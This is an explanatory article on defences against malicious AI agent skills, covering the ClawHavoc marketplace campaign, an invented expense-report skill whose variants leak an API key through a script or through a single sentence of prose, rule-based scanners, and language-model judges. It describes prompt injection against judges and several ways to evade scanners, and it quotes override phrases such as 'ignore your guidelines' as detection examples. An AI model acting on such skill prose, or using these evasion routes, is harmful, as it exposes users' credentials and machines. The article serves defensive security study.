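# Defences against malicious AI agent skills: scanners, formal verification and the missing guarantees

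## Agent skills, the harm they can do, and what counts as a guarantee

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and call online services. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads to gain an ability, such as filling in PDF forms or following a company's software release procedure. Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025 and later published the format as an open standard. Other agents adopted it, and people began publishing skills for strangers to use. By January 2026, two community registries listed 98,380 skills, typically without any security review (Liu, Chen et al., *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, 2026).

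Some people build skills to steal data or take over the agent. Defences against these skills range from scanners that look for known bad patterns to mathematical proofs about what a skill can do, and a clean verdict means something different for each.

### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines the open format, in which a skill is a directory containing at least a SKILL.md file. That file starts with a short block of metadata, followed by instructions in ordinary prose, which can take any form. The only required metadata fields are a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. A skill's author may also add scripts (usually in Python, Bash or JavaScript), reference documents, and static files such as templates to the directory.

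The metadata block serves as the skill's manifest, which describes the skill and, where the format allows, declares its capabilities. A capability is permission to use a resource in a certain way, such as reading the files in one folder or connecting to one network host. The open format has few ways to declare capabilities. A skill's author can mention in a free-text field that the skill needs internet access, and can list the tools it may use in an experimental field called allowed-tools.

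Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that in Claude Code, the agent can use the tools on that list without asking the user first, while every other tool remains callable under the user's ordinary settings. The list therefore doesn't restrict the agent to those tools. Anthropic advises people to review the skills in a code repository before they trust it, "since a skill can grant itself broad tool access". Claude Code also has a disallowed-tools field, which removes tools while the skill is active, but the skill's author fills in that field too.

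Agents load skills in stages to save room in the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) illustrates this with a skill for PDF files. At startup, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill in its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a session. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads that skill's entire SKILL.md. It opens further files only if the task needs them, so it reads the guide to form-filling only when there is a form to fill.

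When an agent runs a skill's script, the model receives the output but not the code, according to Anthropic's product documentation. This saves computation, but it also means the model will often not have read a malicious script that it might have refused to run.

A line in SKILL.md can contain a shell command marked with a special prefix. Claude Code runs the command and inserts its output before the model receives the file, so a document that looks like prose can contain code that runs without the model invoking it. The text of SKILL.md also stays in the conversation for the rest of the session, even though the tool approvals that came with it lapse at the user's next message. A malicious instruction in the file can therefore still influence the agent after it has finished the task the skill was loaded for.

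A skill operates with the agent's authority, which on a developer's laptop is usually that of the person who started the agent. According to Liu and colleagues, installing a skill typically gives it the user's full local privileges with hardly any confirmation. An attacker who gets a skill installed therefore does not need to find a software vulnerability. The possible damage depends on where the agent runs. Anthropic described the container in which its API runs skills as having no network access. A script that posts stolen keys to a remote server would fail there but work on a laptop.

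A skill can do harm through its code or through its prose, and most defences cover one much better than the other. The script side is the code that the skill ships. Its behaviour depends on the code and its inputs, so established program analysis methods apply. The language side is the behaviour that the skill's prose induces in the model that reads it. One model may act on a sentence that another ignores, and no language standard defines what a sentence will make a model do. Prose can also lead a model to write new code or call a tool directly, so the harmful command need not appear in any of the skill's files.

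### The ClawHavoc campaign

The best-known attack through skills is ClawHavoc, an early 2026 campaign on ClawHub, the public marketplace for the self-hosted AI assistant OpenClaw. Anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish there. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy's emergency response team (Antiy CERT), the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January. On 31 January seven accounts published 386 more, 354 of them from a single account. The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and automatic updaters, and some used misspellings of ClawHub's name.

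A typical package held a SKILL.md, a small data file and no malicious code. Koi Security's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes how the attackers instead used a section headed "Prerequisites", which listed a helper program that the skill supposedly needed. For Windows, the section linked to a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot inspect. For macOS, it linked to a page with a command to paste into the terminal. The command decoded a scrambled string and fetched a script from the attackers' server. That script downloaded and launched Atomic Stealer, commercial malware that collects saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

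Accounts differ on who fell for this. Koi Security and Antiy CERT describe a person who copies the command, whereas Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, describes an agent that carries out the steps itself. The same text can deceive both, since either may read SKILL.md as setup instructions.

A handful of the malicious skills on ClawHub hid the attack in code instead. One called better-polymarket contained a working search function for a prediction market. Around line 180 of its script, one added command fetched and ran a remote program that gave the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. Another, rankaj, was presented as a weather tool, but it read the file where the assistant keeps its credentials and sent the contents to an outside address.

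Reports of the episode give three different totals, and the differences come from what each team counted:

- Koi Security first audited all 2,857 skills that ClawHub listed at the time and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from the ClawHavoc campaign and six that used other techniques.
- By 16 February the marketplace had passed 10,700 skills, and Koi's running total had reached 824.
- Antiy CERT counted 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's historical repository, which includes packages that the operators had already removed.

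Antiy's figure dates from 5 February, eleven days before Koi's 824, so the three numbers measure different collections rather than the campaign's growth. Attackers still used the method after the clean-up. In May 2026, Unit 42 found two new skills on ClawHub with the same kind of prerequisite block and a different server behind it.

### An expense-report skill and two malicious variants

Real skills are untidy, so a small invented one, called expense-report, makes it easier to see what each defence can and cannot catch. Its SKILL.md contains instructions for the agent to run a script when the user wants to claim travel costs, and to check the totals afterwards. The script reads the receipts in one folder, fetches exchange rates from one host, and writes a report. Each request to the host can include a short reference, which the agent passes to the script as an argument and the rates provider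 prints on its invoices.

The manifest declares three capabilities: read the receipts folder, contact the rates host, and write the report file. The open format has no dedicated field for capabilities, but its general-purpose metadata field can hold them. The format does not require an agent to enforce them.

In the **script variant**, a smaller version of the rankaj case, the author adds a few lines to the script to read an API key (a password that one program uses to identify itself to another) from the user's environment settings and send it to a host that the manifest does not mention. The author leaves the prose and the manifest unchanged.

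The **prose variant** uses the same script as the honest skill but adds one sentence to SKILL.md. The sentence says that the rates provider requires the user's API key as the reference on each request, and that the agent should use the key the user gave it earlier in the session. If the agent complies, it passes the key to the script like any other reference, and the script sends it to the rates host. The skill's author runs that host and finds the key in its log. Every step falls within the manifest, because the agent opens no file outside the receipts folder and contacts no other host. Whether the key leaks depends on the model, which may comply one time and refuse the next.

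### Detecting signs and proving properties

A heuristic detector flags signs of malice, but finding none does not prove that a skill is safe. For the expense skill, a simple rule would flag any script that both reads environment settings and makes a network request. This rule catches the script variant if its author writes the code plainly, but may miss it if the script assembles the telltale command from fragments at run time. The rule also flags a harmless skill that reads a legitimate key for a paid exchange-rate service.

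Three measures describe how such a tool performs on skills that people have already labelled. For example, a collection of 100 expense skills might contain 90 honest skills, five copies of the script variant and five of the prose variant. Suppose the rule flags four of the script copies, none of the prose copies and two honest skills.

- Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious: 4 of 6, or 67%.
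- Recall is the share of malicious skills that the tool flags: 4 of 10, or 40%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign skills that the tool flags: 2 of 90, or about 2%.

All three are averages over one collection. They are a rough guide to what a user can expect from a similar collection, and a much weaker one to a skill whose author has studied the rule and written the skill to evade it.

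Soundness and completeness, unlike recall, allow no exceptions. Both are defined for a stated property, such as that the script never contacts a host outside the manifest. An analysis is sound for this property if it raises an alarm whenever some run of the script would contact such a host. It is complete if it raises no false alarms, so that every alarm corresponds to a run that really does contact one. Recall of 99% does not make a tool almost sound, because a single missed violation refutes soundness.

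Sound analyses usually work by over-approximation. The analyser computes a summary that includes everything the program can do and possibly things it cannot. Let R be the set of hosts that the script could contact in any run, A the analyser's summary of those hosts, and D the set of hosts that the manifest declares. The analyser guarantees that every host in R is also in A (R ⊆ A). If A ⊆ D, then R ⊆ D, so the script contacts only declared hosts in every run. If A contains a host outside D, the analyser raises an alarm, which may be false because that host may not be in R.

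The honest expense script hard-codes the address of the rates host, so A contains only that host and the check succeeds. If the author moves the address into a settings file, the analyser may have to assume that the file could contain anything. A then becomes "any host", and the check fails even though the skill is honest.

Soundness holds only within the analyser's model of the program. If the model omits one of the ways a Python script can execute text as code, the soundness theorem is still true of the model but does not cover a script that exploits the omission. Whether an alarm is false depends on the property being checked. Suppose an honest expense skill contacts a backup rates host that its author forgot to declare. An alarm is correct if the analyser is checking the skill against its manifest, but false if it is checking for malice.

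### Why no analyser decides every program correctly

No analyser for programs in general can be sound and complete and always give an answer. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

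Suppose the expense skill contains a script that runs a program P and then sends the API key to an undeclared host. P can be any program that only calculates and never touches the network. The script violates its manifest if and only if P finishes, so an analyser that always judged such scripts correctly could be used to determine whether any given P ever stops. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm solves it.

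Fred Cohen reached a similar result for malware in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984). He supposed that a procedure could correctly decide whether any given program is a virus. He then described a program that runs this procedure on itself and infects other programs only if the answer is "not a virus". Whichever answer the procedure gives, it is wrong. The same construction works for skills. The skill's author puts a copy of the analyser in the expense script, and the script sends the key away only if the analyser declares the script clean.

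If the analyser declares the script clean, the script leaks the key. If it raises an alarm, the script does nothing harmful, so the alarm is false, but the only loss is the use of an odd skill. Neither Rice's theorem nor Cohen's argument rules out an analyser that errs only by raising false alarms. Such an analyser is sound, and one that rejects every skill is a trivial example. It is hard to remain sound while accepting most of the skills that honest people write.

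This is more feasible than the theorems may suggest, because they concern all programs, including perverse ones, and an installer has no duty to accept perverse programs. Honest expense scripts tend to name their hosts plainly and follow simple paths. An attacker can always write code that defeats the analyser's understanding, but a sound analyser answers what it cannot follow with an alarm. The burden shifts to honest authors, who have to write code that the analyser can follow and who will sometimes see it reject a good skill. (Real computers have finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle. The number of possible states is so large that this is of no practical help.)

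None of this applies to the prose variant. Its script is the same as the honest skill's, so a sound script analyser would be right to pass it.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Users of a skill may hear that nothing was found, that the skill stays within its permissions, or that it is harmless. Applied to the expense skill, the claims come apart:

| Claim | Honest skill | Script variant | Prose variant |
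|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing was found" | True, barring a false alarm | True if the search misses the added lines | True if the search misses the added sentence |
| "This skill stays within its permissions" | True | False | True |
| "This skill is harmless" | True | False | False |

A scan that finds nothing does not prove that a skill is safe. Cisco acknowledges this in the documentation for its own skill scanner, stating that "no findings does not mean no risk". Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, quotes that line and argues that every existing tool he surveyed has the same limitation. In May 2026, for example, ClawHub's automated audit gave a "Pass" to one of the two skills in which Unit 42 found the prerequisite trap, more than three months after the first public warning.

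The claim about permissions is capability containment, meaning that the skill's effects stay within the capabilities it declares. Bhardwaj asks, "can this skill access resources beyond what it declares?" This question is precise enough to be answered with a proof, unlike the question of whether a skill is malicious. The proof covers all runs of the modelled program, including those no tester has tried, but how useful it is depends on the declaration. A skill that declares access to every file and every host satisfies containment automatically, so a user who approves its manifest learns very little.

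Harmlessness is much harder to define. Unit 42 examined a ClawHub skill called money-radar, which offered advice on banks, brokers and crypto exchanges. It made the agent fetch a product list from the publisher's server and always recommend the links in that list, which earned the publisher a commission. A reasonable manifest would have permitted all of this, because a financial adviser skill is supposed to fetch a list of products and recommend some of them. The skill was harmful because its advice served the publisher's interests instead of the user's. Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty defining a malicious skill. Their definition combines a list of observable behaviours, such as credential theft and hidden functions, with the requirement that the implementation point to intentional abuse and not to a bug. An analyser can check which host a script contacts, but the reviewers had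 to compare what each skill did with what its documentation promised to decide whether the author meant to deceive and whether the user would have objected.

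## Scanners that match rules and signatures

The quickest way to vet a skill is to compare its files with rules that describe earlier attacks. Two open-source programs, Cisco's *Skill Scanner* and NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, do this without running the skill. Both can also send the files to a language model for a second check, but their rule-based checks (heuristic detectors) work without one.

### How a scan turns files into findings

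SkillSpector accepts a folder, a zip file, the address of a Git repository or a single SKILL.md, and goes through every file it finds. A skill can contain a symbolic link, which looks like an ordinary file but points to another place on the disk, so a scanner that follows the link may read private files on the machine where it runs. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.9.4* (2026), released on 12 August, rejects such links.

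NVIDIA says SkillSpector cannot analyse some content, including text in images, encrypted files and compiled programs. Compiled Python is a particular problem because an author can include a compiled file that behaves differently from the readable source next to it. Cisco's scanner checks the integrity of compiled Python files. Since August, SkillSpector has reported a high-severity finding for any skill that contains them.

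Most of the rules are regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. One might match the word `curl`, then any web address, then `| bash`, a common way to download a script and immediately run it. Because these patterns match characters without regard to what the code does, they can flag harmless code. Before NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.5.3* (2026) came out on 4 August, the scanner flagged calls to `RegExp.exec`, a JavaScript function that only searches text but shares part of its name with functions that run code.

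Other rules check prose and metadata. Help Net Security's *SkillSpector* describes rules that detect invisible characters, instructions hidden in comments that a human reviewer would scroll past, and skills with the same trigger as one of the agent's built-in commands.

Malware analysts use the YARA language to describe known malicious files. A YARA rule lists strings or byte sequences and states which of them a file must contain to match. SkillSpector's YARA rules cover known malware, cryptocurrency miners, hacking tools and web shells (scripts that let an attacker control a server remotely). Users of either scanner can add their own rules, for example after a new campaign.

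The scanners can also analyse a Python script as a syntax tree, which a parser builds by splitting the code into nested parts such as function calls and conditions. SkillSpector searches the tree for calls to dangerous functions, such as `exec`, which runs a string as code. Comments and spacing don't affect this search, but a skill's author can still avoid a direct call by writing code that looks up the function by name. NVIDIA added a rule for this trick between May and July 2026, one of four new patterns that brought SkillSpector's total to 68. An author can avoid that rule too by assembling the name from fragments, which may trigger only a medium-severity rule that also matches ordinary code.

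In static taint analysis, the scanner marks where sensitive data enters a script, follows it from variable to variable, and reports a finding if it reaches a network request. In the script variant of expense-report, the API key goes from the environment settings to an undeclared host, and SkillSpector classes this kind of flow as critical. Cisco's scanner offers a similar analysis for Python files, which the user has to switch on, and one for chains of shell commands, which runs by default. It has no data-flow analysis for JavaScript, so it checks JavaScript files only against text patterns unless the user enables a language model or cloud service.

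Finally, SkillSpector looks up the names and versions of the skill's dependencies in OSV.dev, a public database of known vulnerabilities, or in a short built-in list if it has no network access. A match often means only that the author used an outdated package. A separate rule looks for package names that imitate popular ones. Such names are a better sign of malice.

### Scoring the expense-report skill

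SkillSpector converts its findings into a score from 0 to 100. According to NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* documentation, a critical finding adds 50 points, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5. If the skill contains executable scripts, the total is multiplied by 1.3. A score of up to 20 produces the recommendation "SAFE", 21 to 50 "CAUTION", and anything above 50 "DO NOT INSTALL".

The honest expense-report skill could plausibly produce three findings:

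- External Transmission (medium, 10 points), because the script contacts the rates host.
- File Read to Network Exfiltration (high, 25 points), because the script takes the currency and date from each receipt and includes them in its request for a rate.
- Missing Permission Declaration (medium, 10 points), because the author declared the skill's capabilities in the general-purpose metadata field, where the scanner may not look for them.

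The score is 1.3 × (10 + 25 + 10) = 58.5, so SkillSpector advises against installing a benign skill. The first two findings correctly describe what the script does, but the behaviour isn't malicious, because the skill gets its exchange rates by sending a date and a currency code to a declared host. Without the 1.3 multiplier, the score would be 45 and the advice would be "CAUTION".

After reviewing these findings, a user can record them in a baseline, a file of accepted findings that SkillSpector excludes from later scores. The script variant would add two new findings, Env Variable Harvesting (high) and Credential Exfiltration Chain (critical), worth 75 points before the multiplier. The prose variant may add none, because its script is unchanged and its extra sentence contains no stock attack phrase.

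| | Honest skill | Script variant | Prose variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points before the multiplier | 45 | 120 | 45 |
| Score | 58.5 | 100 (156, above the top of the scale) | 58.5 |
| Score with the three findings in a baseline | 0 | 97.5 | 0 |
| Recommendation with the baseline | SAFE | DO NOT INSTALL | SAFE |

The baseline makes the scanner much more useful against the script variant but does not help against the prose variant, which gets the same score as the honest skill in every row.

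These figures follow the published formula, and the program may calculate scores differently. NVIDIA's documentation includes a sample report on a skill that steals credentials by collecting environment variables and posting them to an outside server. The report shows a score of 78 with two high-severity findings, but the formula gives 65 for those findings. NVIDIA's table of patterns lists one of the two, External Transmission, as medium severity. With that rating, the score would fall to 45.5 and the advice would drop to "CAUTION".

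The formula also scores skills without scripts leniently. A single critical finding in a prose-only skill scores exactly 50, which is still "CAUTION". For that rating, SkillSpector returns the same exit code as for "SAFE" (the number a program returns to whatever started it), so an automated installer that checks only this code would let the skill through. Version 2.9.4 introduced a minimum score for high-impact findings, which may have closed this gap, but the release notes do not give the minimum.

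Cisco's scanner reports a skill as safe if it has no high or critical findings, however many medium ones it has, rather than adding up points. Users can choose a strict, balanced or permissive policy, or write their own. NVIDIA's scanner gives a score, but NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* also recommends blocking a release over any high or critical finding until the author fixes it or someone formally accepts it. Under either approach, a person would need to look at the honest expense skill.

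### ClawHub's publication checks

After attackers began to abuse its marketplace, OpenClaw introduced automatic checks for every skill that an author publishes on ClawHub. It built them on VirusTotal, a Google service that runs files through many antivirus engines. The checks work as follows:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into a zip archive with fixed compression settings and timestamps, so that identical contents always produce an identical archive. The archive includes a small file with details of the publisher and earlier versions.
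2. It computes the archive's SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the archive changes.
3. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database and uses the existing verdict if there is one.
4. If VirusTotal has no verdict from its language-model tool, Code Insight, ClawHub uploads the whole archive for a new analysis.

MalwareTips reported that ClawHub blocks downloads of skills flagged as malicious and puts warning labels on suspicious ones. BestHub's *OpenClaw Teams with Google VirusTotal to Tackle AI Agent and Skill Security* adds that ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict and rescans all published skills daily. Rescanning matters because antivirus companies often learn about a malicious file only after people have downloaded it.

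The hash lookup saves time but recognises only exact copies. Since the archive contains the publisher's details, the same malicious files uploaded from a second account should produce a new hash, and detection then depends on the full analysis. VirusTotal's own plugin for OpenClaw, which scans files on the user's machine, is weaker against new instruction files. According to VirusTotal (2026), the plugin by default checks files such as SKILL.md by hash alone, to avoid uploading private prompts, so a newly written malicious SKILL.md has no entry to match.

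By June 2026 ClawHub also published its own audit page for each skill, with a written assessment and a section for SkillSpector. The written assessment is useful because a pattern matcher treats a command the same way in a template as in an attack. For example, the *Release Manager* skill helps developers publish software and contains risky-looking commands for rollbacks, databases and production servers. In its audit, ClawHub explains that these commands are templates that nothing runs automatically, and advises users to approve each one themselves.

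### VirusTotal and the MalTool tests

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on malicious code that no antivirus company had seen. The samples were tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside programs. Like skills, MCP tools are third-party code that runs with the agent's access to the user's files.

The team defined 13 harmful behaviours, including stealing credentials, deleting the agent's memory, encrypting files and overloading the processor. For each behaviour, a language model wrote Python functions, and an automatic verifier ran each one in a controlled environment to confirm that it did the intended harm. The verifier also rejected functions that were too similar to earlier ones. It compared the syntax trees of two functions A and B by counting how often each structure s occurs in them, written A_s and B_s:

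J(A, B) = Σ min(A_s, B_s) / Σ max(A_s, B_s)

The result is 1 if the two trees have the same structures in the same numbers and 0 if they share none. The verifier rejected a function if its similarity to any accepted one was above 0.7. This continued until each behaviour had 100 functions, for a total of 1,300.

To make more realistic samples, the researchers collected 10,573 real tools from three public registries. They inserted a malicious function into 5,727 of them, at a point that always runs when an agent calls the tool. They ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and each performed both its advertised function and the malicious one. They kept the remaining 4,846 tools, from 1,147 code repositories, as benign samples.

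Hu and colleagues counted a sample as detected if at least one of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged it. VirusTotal still missed all 1,300 standalone tools. Usage limits allowed them to submit only 100 altered tools for each of the 13 behaviours, and VirusTotal caught four of these 1,300 altered tools. It raised no false alarms. The researchers also tested Bandit and Semgrep, which look for insecure or suspicious patterns in source code. The table averages the two scanners' results over the 13 behaviours and over all benign repositories.

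| Detector | Standalone malicious tools missed | Altered real tools missed | Benign repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% (sample) | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |

Bandit flags most real repositories whether or not anyone has tampered with them, so it seems to do well on the altered tools. Hu and colleagues give this as one reason several detectors caught more altered tools than standalone ones. Two of the researchers inspected 200 benign tools that at least one detector had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour, so most of these alarms are probably false.

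The study's design made signature matching difficult. Every function was new, the verifier had removed near copies, and the "attacker's server" was a local test address that no blocklist would contain. Real attackers often reuse servers and malware, as those behind ClawHavoc did with Atomic Stealer, which makes them easier to catch. The study counted only the verdicts of antivirus engines, so it provides little evidence about Code Insight, which ClawHub relies on for new skills.

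### Known code and free prose

Fixed patterns work best when an attacker has few ways to do something or repeats what others have done. A Python script that runs a shell command usually calls one of a small number of functions, and a rule can list them all. Malware that criminals sell to many customers contains the same strings in each copy. Once an analyst has found one copy, a YARA rule can find others with almost no effort and few false alarms. The ClawHavoc skills that one account published in bulk were a good target for this kind of rule.

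A rule can catch the phrase "ignore your guidelines", but an attacker can word the same request in many other ways, such as politely, indirectly or in another language. NVIDIA warns that SkillSpector may miss patterns in languages other than English. The ClawHavoc attackers kept their macOS command on a linked web page, so a scanner that reads only the skill's files finds just a link and some setup instructions.

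Making the rules broader doesn't solve this, because legitimate skills use the same words. A rule that flags any sentence telling the agent to include an API key in a request would catch the prose variant of expense-report, but it would also flag the instructions for almost any paid online service. Whether such a sentence is malicious depends on whose key it is and whether the recipient should have it, which may not be clear from the sentence alone. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills*, the documentation for another scanner, reserves "malicious" for high-confidence proof and uses "suspicious" for behaviour that could be harmful or benign depending on context the scanner lacks.

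### What the scanner makers promise

Cisco once advertised "comprehensive threat detection" for its *Skill Scanner* but now promises only "best-effort" detection. It warns that no findings does not mean no risk and that no automated tool can detect every technique, and it recommends manual code review for high-risk uses.

NVIDIA describes SkillSpector as "defense-in-depth, not a sandbox" and says it does nothing to contain a skill that the user installs anyway. Its labels suggest stronger protection, however. The scanner gives skills with a low score the recommendation "SAFE" and returns a field named `safe_to_install` to agents that call it. NVIDIA also claims high recall for the rule-based stage, but its documentation includes no figure or test to support this.

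The makers respond to the missed attacks by saying that scanning is one layer among several. TechInformed reported that OpenClaw, when announcing the VirusTotal checks, warned that they were not a "silver bullet" and that well-hidden malicious instructions could get through. NVIDIA scans skills before adding them to its own catalogue, and offers separate software that limits which files and networks an agent can reach while it runs. A scan takes seconds and needs no cooperation from the skill's author. If it removes the copied and careless attacks, reviewers have more time for the rest.

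This is a good argument for running a scanner, especially against attackers who reuse old code, but it is weaker now that new code is very cheap to produce. Hu and colleagues used commercial language models to create working malicious tools at an average cost of between 1.3 and 3.3 cents each. The argument also assumes that other layers exist. ClawHub approves a skill automatically after a benign verdict, so the scan may be the only layer protecting someone who installs it on an ordinary laptop with full user privileges.

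## Detectors that use language models

A rule-based scanner is likely to miss the prose variant of expense-report, but someone who read the whole skill might notice that a tool for claiming travel costs has no good reason to print the user's API key on an invoice. A language model can also compare a skill's stated purpose with what its instructions and code do. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a skill that tells the agent to summarise the user's SSH keys and include them in its reply. The skill has no suspicious code for a scanner to match, because the keys leave through the conversation.

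### The plain judge

The simplest design is a language-model judge. A program sends a model a description of the threats to look for, followed by the skill's files, and the model returns a verdict, often with a risk score and a reason. The security company Snyk offers a more elaborate version called agent-scan, which users can run on a single SKILL.md or on all their installed skills. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* describes eight scanners, one for each category of threat, that combine several customised judges with deterministic rules.

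The marketplace skills.sh publishes agent-scan's results. skills.sh's *Security Audit* (2026) of a skill called agentscout reports, with a risk score of 0.90, that the skill downloads text and code from arbitrary GitHub repositories and inserts them into a model's prompt, so whoever controls a repository can influence the model. A regular expression could have found the download, but the judge also connected it to the later prompt. A third party could exploit this weakness, but the finding doesn't imply that the skill's author is malicious.

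Snyk claims that its system "understands the intent of the instructions" where ordinary code analysis would find nothing wrong. This claim is hard for outsiders to test. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left agent-scan out of its comparison of detectors because the tool depends on Snyk's private services and database.

All such judges must read text that the attacker wrote. The model receives the prompt and the skill's files as one stream of text, and only its training leads it to treat the prompt as instructions and the files as evidence. An attacker can exploit this with prompt injection, placing instructions to the model in the material it is supposed to examine. For example, the attacker might add a comment to SKILL.md that the security team has already approved the skill. The attacker can also give an innocent explanation for the harmful step, which is harder to spot because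 honest authors explain their code too.

Judges also make mistakes when nobody is trying to persuade them. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a real skill for editing presentations that had one malicious line in a 38-kilobyte JavaScript file. The line decoded a scrambled string and ran it, which gave an attacker a command line on the user's machine. A plain judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 called the skill safe with a confidence of 0.95. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also had a list of the suspicious operations in the code, called it safe too, on the grounds that decoding and running code were necessary for the skill's main function.

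Wu and colleagues tested the plain Opus judge on 906 skills, of which 404 were malicious. It wrongly flagged only three of the 502 benign skills, but it detected 69% of the malicious ones. Most of the malicious skills were synthetic, and it detected 14 of the 44 real ones.

### Filtering before judging

Sending every file to a language model costs money, and the model can flag safe skills or miss malicious ones. Two research systems therefore use cheap checks to decide which skills a model should examine.

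SkillScan, which Liu and colleagues built, has three steps:

1. A static scanner searches the instructions and scripts for risky patterns.
2. LLM Guard, an open-source library, applies ten further scanners for things such as injection attempts, hidden characters and passwords.
3. If either step finds something, Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives the whole skill and returns a verdict, a confidence level and supporting evidence.

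The model can confirm a finding at a confidence of 0.6 but needs 0.8 to overturn one from the static scanner. Liu and colleagues set the higher threshold because a harmless-looking explanation might mislead the model. Of the 31,132 skills they scanned, 12,847 (41%) reached the third step. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), the optional model stage of NVIDIA's SkillSpector builds on this pipeline.

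To measure accuracy, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and found 63 vulnerable ones. The static patterns alone had 71.4% precision and 91.2% recall, while the full pipeline had 86.7% precision and 82.5% recall. The later steps removed many false alarms but also some correct detections. The pipeline missed 11 vulnerable skills, including some that assembled web addresses from fragments and some that described harmful actions in harmless-sounding language. It wrongly flagged eight skills, four of which were legitimate security tools.

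The 86.7% precision is less certain than Liu and colleagues report. Their margin of 4.7 percentage points would fit a sample of 200, but precision depends only on the 60 skills that the pipeline flagged, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 76% to 93%. The study also counts a skill as vulnerable if it contains careless code or risky practices, such as not fixing the versions of its dependencies, so the 86.7% is not the probability that a flagged skill is malicious.

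The verdicts also vary between runs and with the wording of the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that 94.5% of the verdicts were identical when they ran the model three times on the same candidates, and 91% were identical across three wordings of the prompt.

*SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) filters more aggressively. Its first layer, which uses no language model, combines about 60 text patterns with counts of risky operations in the code, a check for names that imitate popular skills, and signs of pressure in the prose, such as "do not tell". A skill that scores below 0.3 out of 1 passes as safe. This layer scanned 49,592 ClawHub skills in 31 minutes on a $440 single-board computer and sent 14% of them to the next layer.

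In the second layer, the model Kimi 2.5 answers four questions in parallel, giving each a risk score from 0 to 1:

- Do the instructions match the stated purpose? (I)
- Does the purpose justify the permissions? (P)
- Do the instructions conceal anything or bypass safety checks? (C)
- Do the scripts match SKILL.md? (F)

The total is 0.35·I + 0.25·P + 0.25·C + 0.15·F, and a skill that scores at least 0.4 goes to the third layer. The largest weight is 0.35, so one answer with the highest possible risk score is not enough on its own to send a skill there.

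The third layer is a jury of three models from different developers. A unanimous vote is final. If the models disagree, each reviews the others' evidence and votes again. Two votes for "malicious" are then enough to classify the skill as malicious, while a skill with two votes for "safe" is treated as malicious until a person reviews it.

Hou and Yang tested the layers on 390 skills, 55 of them malicious. They also tested two rule-based scanners, ClawVet and Kurt Payne's SkillScan, which is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' system of the same name.

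| Detector | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawVet | 16% | 53% | 45% |
| Payne's SkillScan | 15% | 100% | 92% |
| SkillSieve, first layer | 34% | 100% | 32% |
| SkillSieve, first two layers | 66% | 100% | 8% |
| SkillSieve, all layers | 91% | 95% | 1.5% |

The first layer has perfect recall partly because Hou and Yang chose its threshold using the same collection they tested it on. They set the threshold at 0.3, knowing that the lowest-scoring malicious skill had scored 0.35. A new attack could easily score below the threshold. The prose variant of expense-report might, in which case it would never reach a language model.

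The jury removed 23 of the 28 false alarms left by the second layer, but it also cleared three malicious skills. It can clear a skill only by unanimous vote, so all three models must have been wrong about each of these. Their errors were not independent, even though the models came from different developers.

Filtering saves money. Hou and Yang estimate that scanning a skill costs about $0.04 if it reaches the models, or $0.006 on average across the archive. Scanning all of ClawHub with filtering would cost $297, compared with $496 for sending every skill to a single model.

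The second layer also helped with unfamiliar packages. Hou and Yang ran SkillSieve on 52 packages for Feishu, a workplace platform, and the first layer flagged 14. One was an email skill whose documentation quoted "Ignore previous instructions" as an example of text to block. The second layer cleared this skill and 12 others. The one still flagged stored a password in an unprotected file.

*SkillSecurer* (2026) describes a newer detector, Locate-and-Judge, that uses a small local model as the filter. The small model ranks the passages in a skill by how suspicious they are, and a larger model reads only the top ones. On a set of test attacks, the small model ranked the malicious passage first in only 19% of cases. When the larger model read the top ten passages, the detector reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 72%.

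### Extracting facts before judging

An attacker can spread an attack over several files that each look harmless. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a skill for diagnosing connection problems. SKILL.md asks the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files, a settings file adds the user's Amazon cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Only someone who considers all three files together can see the theft.

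Their system, MalSkills, makes these connections in three stages. It first extracts security-sensitive operations, such as reading a file, running a command or contacting a server. A set of 2,665 rules finds these operations in code written in ten programming languages, and a language model looks for any the rules miss, including those described only in prose. The model's prompt begins, "You are extracting evidence facts, not verdicts", and the model must return each fact in a fixed format with line numbers. If the model keeps finding the same operation in different skills, MalSkills can add a rule for it after testing the rule on other data.

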